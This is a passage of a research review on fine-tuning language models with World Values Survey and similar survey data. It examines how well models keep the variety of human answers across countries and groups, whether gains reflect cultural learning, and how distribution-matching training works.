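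The models were consistently worse at reproducing the pattern of differences between groups than at matching each group's answers. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median score for matching answers was about 0.83. The median score for reproducing which groups resemble each other was about 0.06, where 0 means no correspondence with the survey.

### Large differences between countries

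After Ziaei trained Tulu 3 70B on survey answers with DPO, the spread of the model's answers was on average half that of human answers. The ratio ranged from 0.11 to 0.87 across countries.

| Country | Exact match | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 |
| Germany | 56.9% | 0.71 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 |
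| China | 53.9% | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 |

This problem shows up in the Wasserstein distance, which averaged 0.65 for the seven non-Western countries and 0.40 for the five Western ones. It does not show up in accuracy. The model was more accurate for Nigerians than for Britons, and most accurate for Indonesians.

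Britain's figure is somewhat too high because the survey did not ask Britons about wife-beating, the one question on which the model gave everyone the same answer. With a zero for that question, Britain's average would be about 0.73, close to the other Western countries. The gap between Western countries and Nigeria would still be very large. Less informative personas can't explain it either, since by Ziaei's estimate Nigerian personas are about as informative about people's answers as German ones.

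Most of the gap opened before the survey training, when general SFT turned the pre-trained model into an assistant:

| Stage | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| General SFT | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| General DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| DPO on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

General SFT, or the change of prompt that came with it, created a gap of 0.38. Survey training widened the gap only from 0.37 to 0.43. Ziaei suspects that the pre-training data contain less material about the non-Western countries but did not measure this.

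Qwen 3.5 9B is an exception. Its gap was never more than 0.08, and it disappeared after SFT on survey answers, with a retention of 0.68 for both groups of countries. In all the other post-trained models, the gap was between 0.20 and 0.43. Survey training does not always favour Western countries, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the original model.

### The lowest-aligned Nigerians

Zhang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning severely disrupts alignment "across all model families" for the Nigerian cohort with the lowest alignment. Their figures support this only for the models they trained without American and Australian data.

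| Model | Before training | Trained on all 14 countries | Trained without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |

With the full data, three models improved for this cohort and three got worse, one of them by only 0.2 points. Without the American and Australian examples, all six got worse, by between 1.3 and 12.3 points. If Western data were crowding out Nigerian opinion, we would expect removing those examples to improve the results.

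Zhang and colleagues do not report the cohort's size, how they defined it, or whether they chose it before or after training. They had only 80 Nigerian respondents in total. If they chose the group that scored lowest after training, chance alone would produce some of the decline. Qwen2.5's loss of 14 points is still large for a model whose overall alignment rose.

### From Americans to elderly Chinese people

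Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to help the groups a model represents worst by training it on those groups. From their 63 personas, they picked the five the model represented worst on the question about the importance of God, measured by Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1. Because small groups give unreliable distances, they ranked the personas by the lower end of each confidence interval.

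For Bielik, the Polish model, all five personas were American. One was a man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Of the real men in this group, 37 per cent rated the importance of God at 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90 per cent of the time.

The training data consisted of each group's most common answers to 236 other survey questions, none of them about religion. After training, the distance on the question about God fell for all five groups, by 16.8 per cent on average. For the other 58 groups it rose slightly, by 0.019, which was not statistically significant. But this small average combined large changes in opposite directions. The distance rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups and fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak ones. The reported changes imply these averages:

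| Personas | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| China (23) | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| Slovakia (23) | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| United States (17, including the five targets) | 0.288 | 0.277 |
| All 63 | 0.232 | 0.245 |

The average error across all 63 groups went up. The five worst-served groups were now all Chinese: men aged 65 or over at each of the three levels of education, women aged 65 or over with little education, and women aged 50 to 64 with little education. The highest distance for any group rose from 0.365 to 0.439. The new highest was for the least educated men aged 65 or over, whose own distance had more than tripled.

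Czolgowski and Iyasele's explanation is that Bielik began to give more religious answers for everyone. This made it represent Slovaks better, since their average rating of 6.4 is close to the American 6.7, and Chinese people worse, since their average is 2.8. The explanation also casts doubt on the two researchers' view that Bielik had learned how particular groups of Americans respond. Bielik's answers improved for six of the 12 American groups outside the training data and got worse for the other six.

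The same procedure made Qwen3 4B worse at representing most Chinese groups. Its five worst-served groups were all Chinese men, and training on their answers increased the distance for four of them. The distance also grew for 16 of the 18 other Chinese groups, while it shrank for 15 of the 17 American groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that earlier training on human preferences had made Qwen avoid irreligious answers, and that the model was too small to learn much from 1,003 examples. The adapter may instead have learned which numbers were common in the training answers, and little about what Chinese people believe. Nobody has tested these explanations, and one question and three countries are too few to establish how common such shifts are.

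### How should gains and losses be added up?

Whether a change is an improvement overall depends on how much weight the worst-served groups get. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, discuss a family of formulas for combining people's ratings of a model's answers. The formulas can also combine scores for groups:

$$W(\alpha) = \left[\,\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\,\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

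Here $j_1$ to $j_n$ are the scores of the $n$ groups, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly inequality counts against a model. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the ordinary average. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the formula's limit, the geometric mean. As $\alpha$ grows towards infinity, only the lowest score matters.

Suppose one model scores 80, 80 and 40 for three groups, and another scores 70, 70 and 55. The first has the higher average, 66.7 against 65, so a researcher who reports only the average, in effect choosing $\alpha = 0$, would rank it first. At $\alpha = 1$, which gives the geometric mean, the second model is ahead, with 64.6 against 63.5. Its lowest score is also 15 points higher.

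Bielik got worse at both extremes, and the average distance and the largest distance on the worst-served list both rose. Yet the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries fell from 0.115 to 0.060, mainly because the answers for Chinese people got worse. More equal scores therefore don't always mean that a model has improved. Scores for different groups also may not be fully comparable. More than half of Chinese respondents chose 1, so a model can match them fairly well with a narrow range of answers, whereas American answers cluster at both ends of the scale.

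### When one answer is enough

Losing variety does no harm on some questions, such as the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees. It is harder to judge whether the loss matters when the question is whether a man is justified in beating his wife, which the survey scores from 1 (never justifiable) to 10. After DPO, Tulu's answer was 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average human answer was 2.23 in Nigeria, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 3.44 in Kenya.

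This answer is badly wrong as a simulation of Kenyan opinion. A charity that used it to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would conclude that nobody needed persuading. But the answer is right as advice. A Kenyan man who asks an assistant whether he may hit his wife should be told that he may not, and a model that drew its reply from the national distribution of opinion would sometimes tell him that he may. Even when giving advice, a model may need to describe a range of opinion that it should not imitate. For example, an assistant helping a Kenyan woman leave a violent husband should take into account that some of her relatives may side with him.

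Ziaei believes that Tulu learned the socially desirable answer. The results can't distinguish this from following the majority, because most respondents gave that answer too.

This objection does little to excuse the result for Nigeria. The retention of 0.11 is an average over six questions, so even if Tulu had given all Nigerians the same answer about family as well as wife-beating, its retention on the other four would average only about 0.17. Those four concern the government, religious institutions, women in politics and homosexuality, and a simulation that leaves out disagreement about them is of little use.

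*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the task determines what kind of variety is useful. A question with one correct answer needs none. A mathematics problem allows different methods but not different results, while a request for advice calls for different views. The paper's example of advice is what to give for Mother's Day. A man asking whether he may hit his wife also wants advice, so the variety that is useful depends on the harm an answer could do as well as on the type of task. The paper's user study doesn't resolve this, because its 22 participants judged whether two answers were meaningfully different, not whether the difference was welcome.

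### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can reflect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers to a question, for instance in one long reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does, like the faithful sampler.

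| Kind | Suitable use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Advice on disputed questions | Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Assistants that users can customise | Broad labels, such as a nationality, encourage stereotypes |
| Distributional | Simulated surveys | The model repeats harmful views as often as people express them |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies cultural alignment as a use of steerable pluralism. But people of one nationality disagree, so a faithful answer for "a Nigerian" would have to be a range or a distribution. A model might change its answer when the prompt names Nigeria, but as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a response does not show that the model represents the perspective faithfully.

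The definitions don't remove the difficulty with the wife-beating question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. On popularity alone, the view that a man may sometimes beat his wife could qualify in Kenya. They therefore allow further restrictions, such as safety rules, and suggest that a similar limit could keep a distributional model from repeating harmful views. With that limit, the model would again answer "never justifiable" for everyone, which is safe but useless to the charity. Sorensen and colleagues also accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and that random variation is undesirable in settings such as customer support.

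A model that looks uniform in a survey test may still present several views in conversation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that longer replies typically include a few perspectives, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do this. Zhang and colleagues, like Ziaei, asked models only for option numbers, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning also narrows longer answers.

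### When a model replaces people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* why uniform answers can harm the people they are supposed to represent. They asked 3,200 people in the United States and four language models from 2023 open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society and what people think about immigration. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and the models answered as members of each.

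The models' answers were less varied than people's in nearly every comparison. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers tended to fall into only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. The human answers varied more, and one participant used both "he" and "they".

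Wang and colleagues do not consider this flattening harmful in itself, since condensing knowledge into a few answers is part of what makes language models useful. It becomes harmful when a model replaces participants from groups that others have long portrayed as all alike, because this reinforces the portrayal and people with first-hand experience lose their say. A more accurate model would no longer reinforce the portrayal, but those people would still lose their say.

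Wang and colleagues accept that the harm of simulating a group depends on the reason for doing it. The harm is greatest for questions that only members of the group can answer, such as what it is like to be a woman. It is smaller for labelling offensive posts, where identity made little difference to the answers. Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas can often avoid demographic labels, because random personas with details such as pets and favourite meals produced at least as much variety. Wang and colleagues consider simulation more defensible in pilot studies that supplement human participants, or where taking part would distress people.

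They predict that newer models trained on ordinary online text, whose writers seldom state their identity, will have the same problems. They do not predict this for training data that link answers to the people who gave them, as the World Values Survey does. Training on survey data could therefore help in principle, but linking answers to people is not enough. Tulu was trained on answers from thousands of Nigerians and still kept only 11 per cent of the spread among them.

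## Does a higher score mean that the model has learned the culture?

A higher cultural alignment score is only partial evidence that a model has learned the culture. After training on survey answers, models' responses depend more on which country the prompt names, but most models keep over half of their gain when the prompt names the wrong country. Adapters trained for one culture often do worse on that culture's texts than adapters trained for another. The gains also don't carry over reliably to other tasks, although in one comparison culturally fine-tuned models gave fewer stereotyped answers.

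### Naming the wrong country

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models to match national answer distributions on 150 World Values Survey questions in 46 countries. They then tested the models on new countries (eight in Africa and eleven with medium national incomes), on new questions about politics, and on both at once. The question asking Andorrans about their interest in politics was one of the new ones.

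Llama 3 8B Instruct improved the most. Its average similarity to the survey, measured as 1 minus JSD, rose from 0.613 to 0.823. It scored 0.881 and 0.890 on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions.

As a control, the researchers replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. For example, a prompt might ask how someone from Peru would answer, but the researchers would still compare the result with Egypt's answers. The trained model scored 0.786 on this test, keeping 0.173 of its 0.210 gain, about four fifths, without being told the correct country.

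| Model | Before training | Trained, random country | Trained, right country | Share of gain kept with a random country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 68% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 82% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 90% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 70% |
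| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 79% |

With a random country, all seven models ended up between 0.786 and 0.796, whatever their starting scores. The part of the gain that did not depend on the country was therefore largest for the models that started lowest. The Instruct version of Llama 3 started far behind the base version, probably because general post-training had taught it to put too much probability on one option. Much of its gain may come from spreading its probability more evenly. For example, Andorra's answers on interest in politics were spread fairly evenly, so a model that gave every option the same probability would score about 0.99.

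Cao and colleagues interpret the control more favourably. Naming a random country instead of the right one lowered the score by an average of 0.005 before training and 0.026 after. (Their text gives drops of 3.7 and 16.7 per cent, which don't match their table of results.) They conclude that the trained models are more sensitive to the country and capture more cultural nuance. The claim about sensitivity is well supported, since the effect grew in all seven models. Four of the five test sets also used countries that were not in the training data, so the models had to rely on what they already knew about those countries or on similar countries.

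However, this sensitivity carries over poorly to new topics. For Llama 3 Instruct, naming the right country added 0.056 on familiar questions but only 0.024 on new ones. The order of the options mattered about as much as the country. Shuffling the options lowered the model's average from 0.823 to 0.782, slightly below its average with a random country.

The control is limited because people in different countries agree on many things, such as the importance of family. Even a model with perfect knowledge of every country would therefore score fairly well when told the wrong one. To interpret the four fifths properly, we would need to know how closely the survey answers of two random countries match.

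A related baseline uses the average answers of the training countries. Cao and colleagues report that it scored 0.509 and 0.518 on familiar questions. These scores are suspiciously low, because their trained model scored over 0.82 on the same questions with a random country. By contrast, *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports that most fine-tuned models stayed close to the average of their training data and improved little on it.

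### More sensitive, but not always more varied

Before training, the base version of Llama 3 gave almost the same distribution of answers for every country, while the Instruct version's distributions varied more. Training made the base version's distributions slightly more varied and the Instruct version's less varied. Both versions still varied less between countries than the survey answers do, and Cao and colleagues found no consistent link between how much the distributions varied and how accurate they were.

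Naming the right country thus helped the Instruct version more after training, even though its answers for different countries had grown more alike. This can happen if much of the original variation between countries was wrong. Before training, naming the right country improved its score by only 0.014, so its answers changed with the country but did not come much closer to what people there had said.

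The trained models also did better on a different survey, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Llama 3 Instruct's similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in ten countries from the training data and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the medium-income countries. The share of cases in which it picked the most common answer rose from 47 to 56 per cent in the first group and from 45 to 57 per cent in the second. The training helped beyond the World Values Survey, but Cao and colleagues report no random-country control for Pew, so the gain may again be mostly general.

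### American examples for an Arab test

In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) found an even weaker link between the gain in score and whether the examples came from the culture being tested. They used about 3,200 statements about everyday life in 13 Arab countries, on subjects such as food, weddings and family relationships. Each statement has one correct completion and two wrong ones. They adapted models with 12 examples from one country, either by placing the examples in the prompt or by training on them with DITTO, a variant of DPO that teaches a model to prefer the examples to its own answers.

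They also tried examples from the United States and two Indonesian regions, Aceh and Papua. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions about Arab countries:

| Source of the 12 examples | Examples in the prompt | Training with DITTO |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 67.2% |
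| Papua | 71.1% | 67.2% |

Almheiri and colleagues interpret this as knowledge transferring between cultures. It seems more likely that the examples taught Qwen how to handle the task, since 12 facts about American life contain hardly any information about Jordanian weddings. A second test supports this explanation. When the researchers measured which completion Qwen assigned the highest probability, without a multiple-choice format, it scored 32.9 per cent before training, about the same as guessing. Training with Arab examples raised this by only 0.3 points on average.

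ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, scored 69.9 per cent on the multiple-choice questions before DITTO training. Training with Arab examples left the score at 70.0 per cent, while training with American examples raised it to 73.3. Arab examples did slightly better in one setting, where the examples were placed in the prompt. There, ALLaM assigned the highest probability to the correct completion 39.9 per cent of the time with Arab examples and 38.7 per cent with American ones.

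### Ten adapters for ten cultures

If survey training teaches a culture, an adapter trained on Korean answers should judge Korean texts better than adapters trained on other cultures' answers. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Surveys to Narratives*, using CultureLLM's reworded survey questions. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, defined mostly by language, and tested every adapter on every culture's texts. The 68,607 test texts came from 59 datasets, and the models had to decide whether each was offensive.

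To summarise the results, they defined a distinctiveness score. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the F1 score of the adapter for culture $i$ on the texts of culture $j$. The score for $n$ cultures is

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Each fraction is the score of a culture's own adapter on that culture's texts, divided by the best score any adapter gets on them. If the Arabic adapter scored 20 on Arabic texts and the best adapter scored 40, the fraction would be 0.5. The total is 1 if every adapter is the best on its own culture.

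Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.76. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were the best on their own texts, and the Arabic adapter was the second worst on Arabic texts. The Spanish adapter, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, was the best for eight of the ten cultures. Using it for every culture would have achieved 98 per cent of the best available result on average, compared with 76 per cent from using each culture's own adapter.

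A high distinctiveness score is harder to interpret than a low one. If all ten adapters behaved identically, every fraction and the total would be 1, even though the adapters would not be distinct. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.92 after survey training, but its average task score hardly changed, so its adapters may have had little effect.

### Better judgement or fewer unusable answers?

Survey training improved the average task score of only one of the four models. All four gave fewer invalid answers, such as nonsense or replies that ignored the instructions.

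| Model | F1 before training | F1 after | Invalid answers before | Invalid answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4 | 39.2 | 13.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.1 | 48.5 | 9.4% | 0% |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training improves how well a model follows instructions, but not necessarily its understanding of cultural values. An invalid answer cannot be correct, so a model that gives fewer of them can score higher even if its judgement stays the same. If the score of the base version of Llama had risen only in proportion to its number of valid answers, it would have reached about 25.4, which would account for roughly half of the gain. The other three models' scores fell even though they gave more valid answers, so their judgement may have got worse. The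 CultureLLM paper had reported a clear gain for GPT-3.5 on these kinds of tests, so the benefit evidently depends on the model.

A joint adapter gives further reason for doubt. When the researchers trained one adapter for Llama Instruct on all ten cultures together, it scored 34.6, well above the 28.0 of the separate adapters. The survey examples in their training format do not name a culture, so the joint adapter apparently learned from conflicting answers to the same questions without any way to tell the cultures apart. This training is very unlikely to have taught it ten sets of values, though it could have taught it to choose an option.

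### Adding stories about norms

Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers give a model too little information about how people behave. They added Wikipedia articles about each culture and examples from NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them. In one British story, Elena asks her friend Tom whether it is a good time to visit and when he would like her to leave. The model has to decide whether her behaviour is socially acceptable.

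The table shows the distinctiveness score for each set of training data, with the average F1 score on offensive texts in brackets:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 (29.6) | 0.81 (39.2) | 0.92 (48.1) |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 (31.2) | 0.80 (37.3) | 0.90 (46.0) |
| Norm stories | 0.85 (38.4) | 0.79 (37.1) | 0.91 (48.3) |
| Survey and norm stories | 0.89 (40.9) | 0.83 (40.0) | 0.94 (47.7) |
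| All three | 0.76 (38.2) | 0.73 (37.9) | 0.86 (44.1) |

(Llama's task score after survey training is 29.6 here and 28.0 in the earlier comparison, because the paper gives both figures.)

Adding norm stories to the survey answers raised distinctiveness in all three models, and it also raised Llama's task score by 11 points. The drop in invalid answers can't explain most of this gain, because their share fell only from 10.8 to 8.9 per cent. The gain is better evidence of cultural learning than the survey results. However, deciding whether a character in a story behaved acceptably is also good practice for deciding whether a post is offensive in any culture. Gemma and Qwen gained little or nothing on the task, and using all three sources made every model less distinctive than using only the survey and stories.

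The researchers also tested the adapters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as mathematics and biology. They write that survey training improved the Instruct version of Llama, but in their results the average score fell for both versions, from 45.4 to 42.8 for Instruct and from 35.1 to 33.6 for the base version. Scores varied widely between adapters. With the base version, the Bengali adapter scored 48.7 and the English one 23.0. Opinions from Bangladesh are very unlikely to have taught the model biology, so the adapters probably changed how it answers multiple-choice questions, and perhaps also what it knows. Training on norm stories alone reduced Llama Instruct's score to 19.6, and 72 per cent of its answers were invalid.

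Other cultural data can also fail to help on cultural tests. Sahu and colleagues trained a small multilingual model further on culture-rich data and tested it on five benchmarks, three of them about culture. The largest improvement was 0.2 points, and one score fell by 5.0.

### Fewer stereotypes in open answers

The most favourable evidence comes from open questions, such as whether families should serve alcohol at all their gatherings. In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) compiled 1,500 prompts about 30 areas of culture, from festivals to fashion design, using a UNESCO classification. They compared CultureLLM and CulturePark with models that had no cultural fine-tuning and counted four kinds of failure. The table shows three of them and the share of answers with at least one failure of any kind. Context collapse means applying a norm from one setting to another where it does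 not belong.

| Model | Stereotyping | Treating a culture as uniform | Context collapse | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturePark | 10.9% | 15.8% | 11.7% | 36.4% |
| CultureLLM | 13.7% | 18.4% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
| H³Fusion (general alignment) | 18.9% | 22.1% | 17.0% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 18.8% | 22.9% | 17.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6% | 23.5% | 18.8% | 54.9% |

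The culturally fine-tuned models did better on every measure, including the one for the fourth kind of failure, answers so cautious that they lose their cultural content. This result is encouraging because neither model's training consisted of questions like these, and a model that had learned only to pick survey options would be unlikely to improve on them. It also suggests that training data full of generalisations, such as CulturePark's opinions of "the Arabian", need not make a model's open answers more stereotyped than those of other models.

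However, the comparison doesn't show that cultural training caused the difference. Kashyap and colleagues did not test the same model before and after training, so the models may have differed in other ways. Two models without cultural fine-tuning also did at least as well as CulturePark on the study's overall score for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched CulturePark at 49.1, and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher at 50.3.

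The tests were also only in English, and the overall scores came from automated judges, which may reward tact more than knowledge. In the paper's example of a good answer about alcohol, the model replies that practices vary and recommends considering people's cultural, religious and personal preferences. A model could give this answer without knowing anything about a particular culture.

### Does the wording of the training data matter?

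Gains on cultural tests may also depend on features of the training text that have little to do with culture. In *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 160 models from three families on Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets, including exam questions, news and social media posts. They measured ten properties of each dataset, such as its range of vocabulary and how similar its texts were in meaning, and combined these properties into three main dimensions for each language. They then compared the dimensions with the models' results on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms.

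Some of the correlations were strong, but they differed between models and tests. Datasets that ranked high on the first Arabic dimension, which mainly reflects similarity of meaning, were associated with better results for Llama on one knowledge test (a correlation of 0.85) and worse results for Mistral on a test of values (−0.77). Each language had only nine to 13 datasets, so a single correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 (for nine datasets) to 0.55 (for 13) to be statistically significant. The researchers calculated many correlations, so some would be this strong by chance.

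They therefore ran a more direct test in Arabic. From the same datasets, they selected about 2,000 examples that ranked high on a dimension, 2,000 that ranked low and 2,000 at random, and trained the models on each set. Examples with a richer vocabulary gave better average results than random ones for all three models. Selecting for similarity of meaning or for surface variety often made no difference or made the results worse.

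Masoud and colleagues suggest that a richer vocabulary exposes a model to more words without moving it far from what it learned in pre-training. If so, some of the gain on cultural tests comes from better Arabic rather than a better understanding of Arab culture. Their random sets were also in Arabic and came from the same sources, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Comparing against a control model trained on general Arabic text could separate them. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses such a control to study whether cultural training helps models understand Arabic idioms and proverbs.

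### Do stated values predict actions?

A model that has learned a country's survey answers may not apply the values they express when it gives advice or makes a decision. Eren and colleagues warn that a model moved closer to a country on the cultural map will not necessarily behave appropriately in conversation or policy analysis.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared what models state with what they choose. It combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as work and religion, and 56 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory. For each combination, a model first rated how much it agreed with the value, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that did not. For work in India, for example, one model rejected the value "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team and ensure that everyone kept to its deadlines.

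The size of the gap depends on the measure. For the seven models tested, the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, but models accepted most values, so the two could easily agree by chance. Shen and colleagues therefore also calculated an F1 score for the values a model rejects, on which they say random guessing would get about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.56, while GPT-3.5 scored only 0.18 because it often rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. GPT-4o-mini was also less consistent for some countries than others, scoring 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines.

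Some of these mismatches may be errors in the test. A language model wrote the actions, and when people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90, they judged 88 per cent to be correct. The remaining 12 per cent is nearly as large as the gap. The forced choice is also crude, since a manager who sets deadlines doesn't necessarily value power over others.

Other studies disagree about how well questionnaires predict behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questionnaire items with concrete situations and found that models' descriptions of themselves did not predict what they did. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that values and actions were only weakly linked in both models and people, so a model that reproduced human culture faithfully would also show some gap between them. Dang and colleagues turned survey questions into dilemmas. When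 they checked the dilemmas against human responses, they found a closer link, with direct survey answers significantly predicting the choices for most of the values they tested.

None of these studies tested models before and after cultural fine-tuning, so they don't show whether training on survey answers changes how a model acts. Prompting alone often doesn't change how it acts. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), simulated people were given value profiles based on the World Values Survey and held conversations, and another model then judged which values they had expressed. For every model tested, fewer than half of the simulated people stayed faithful to their profiles. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes a more direct way to test fine-tuning, which is to train a model on survey-style questions about Schwartz's values and then measure its behaviour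 in situations outside the survey.

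## Can training raise accuracy and keep the variety of answers?

Some training methods raise a model's accuracy and bring the spread of its answers closer to the spread among people. The most direct method trains the model on the full distribution of a group's answers instead of only the most common one. Other methods change the reward in reinforcement learning, select the training examples more carefully, or correct the model's answers after training. These methods differ in how they affect the spread within groups, the differences between groups, and the model's behaviour outside surveys, and no study has tested any one method on all three.

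### Training on the whole distribution

One American survey item asks what priority the government should give to spending more on education. Suppose a model gives the first answer 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent. The last column of the table gives the model's probability minus the human share.

| Answer | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% | 97% | +0.432 |
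| Important, but not a top priority | 34.0% | 1% | −0.330 |
| A lower priority | 8.2% | 1% | −0.072 |
| Should not be done | 3.9% | 1% | −0.029 |

Distribution training uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human shares $p_k$ to the model's probabilities $q_k$ as its loss:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If $z_k$ is the model's internal score for option $k$, then $\log q_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The human shares are fixed and add up to 1, so the derivative of the loss is simply

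$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

which is the last column of the table. Each training step lowers the score of an option that the model chooses too often and raises the score of one it chooses too rarely, until the two distributions match. If the target were the most common answer alone, its share would be 1 and training would push the model even closer to certainty.

The order of the two distributions in the formula matters. The loss is 1.11 for the model in the table and 0.35 for a model that gives every option the same probability, so giving common answers too little probability raises the loss more than spreading probability too widely. With $p$ and $q$ swapped, the losses would be 0.50 and 0.47.

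SFT on individual respondents' answers has the same target on average, but sampling error can make the model too uniform. Skobelev and colleagues prove that random error in the fitted probabilities increases how often two of the model's answers agree. Suppose people are split 50 to 50, and two training samples produce models that split 60 to 40 and 40 to 60. The models are right on average, but two answers from either model agree 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two people's answers. Systematic error can offset this effect, so a model trained on little data may instead become too varied.

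Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's agreement rate differs from the human one by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$. On the education item, two randomly chosen people agree 41 per cent of the time. A KL loss of 0.01 would therefore guarantee only that the model's agreement rate is between 31 and 51 per cent, so the guarantee is useful only if training gets very close to the human distribution.

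### Results on new questions and groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this objective in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They compiled SubPOP, a set of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 answer distributions for 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, Republicans and people without a high school diploma. They trained four models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, then tested them on OpinionQA, a collection of other questions from the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey.

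The results for Llama 2 7B show how much the target matters. The numbers are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No training, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 100 copies of each question, answered in the human proportions | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Whole distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

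Giving every option the same probability scores 0.178 on OpinionQA, so the untrained model was barely better than guessing. Training on the most common answer helped only a little. Copying each question 100 times worked almost as well as using the whole distribution, as the derivation predicts, but needed 100 times as many examples.

Distribution training reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 40 per cent across the four models compared with the best prompt, according to the paper's table, although the text gives a maximum of 46 per cent. The best result was 0.094, three times the distance of 0.031 between a group's answers and a random resample of the same people. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for Mistral 7B only from 0.096 to 0.07.

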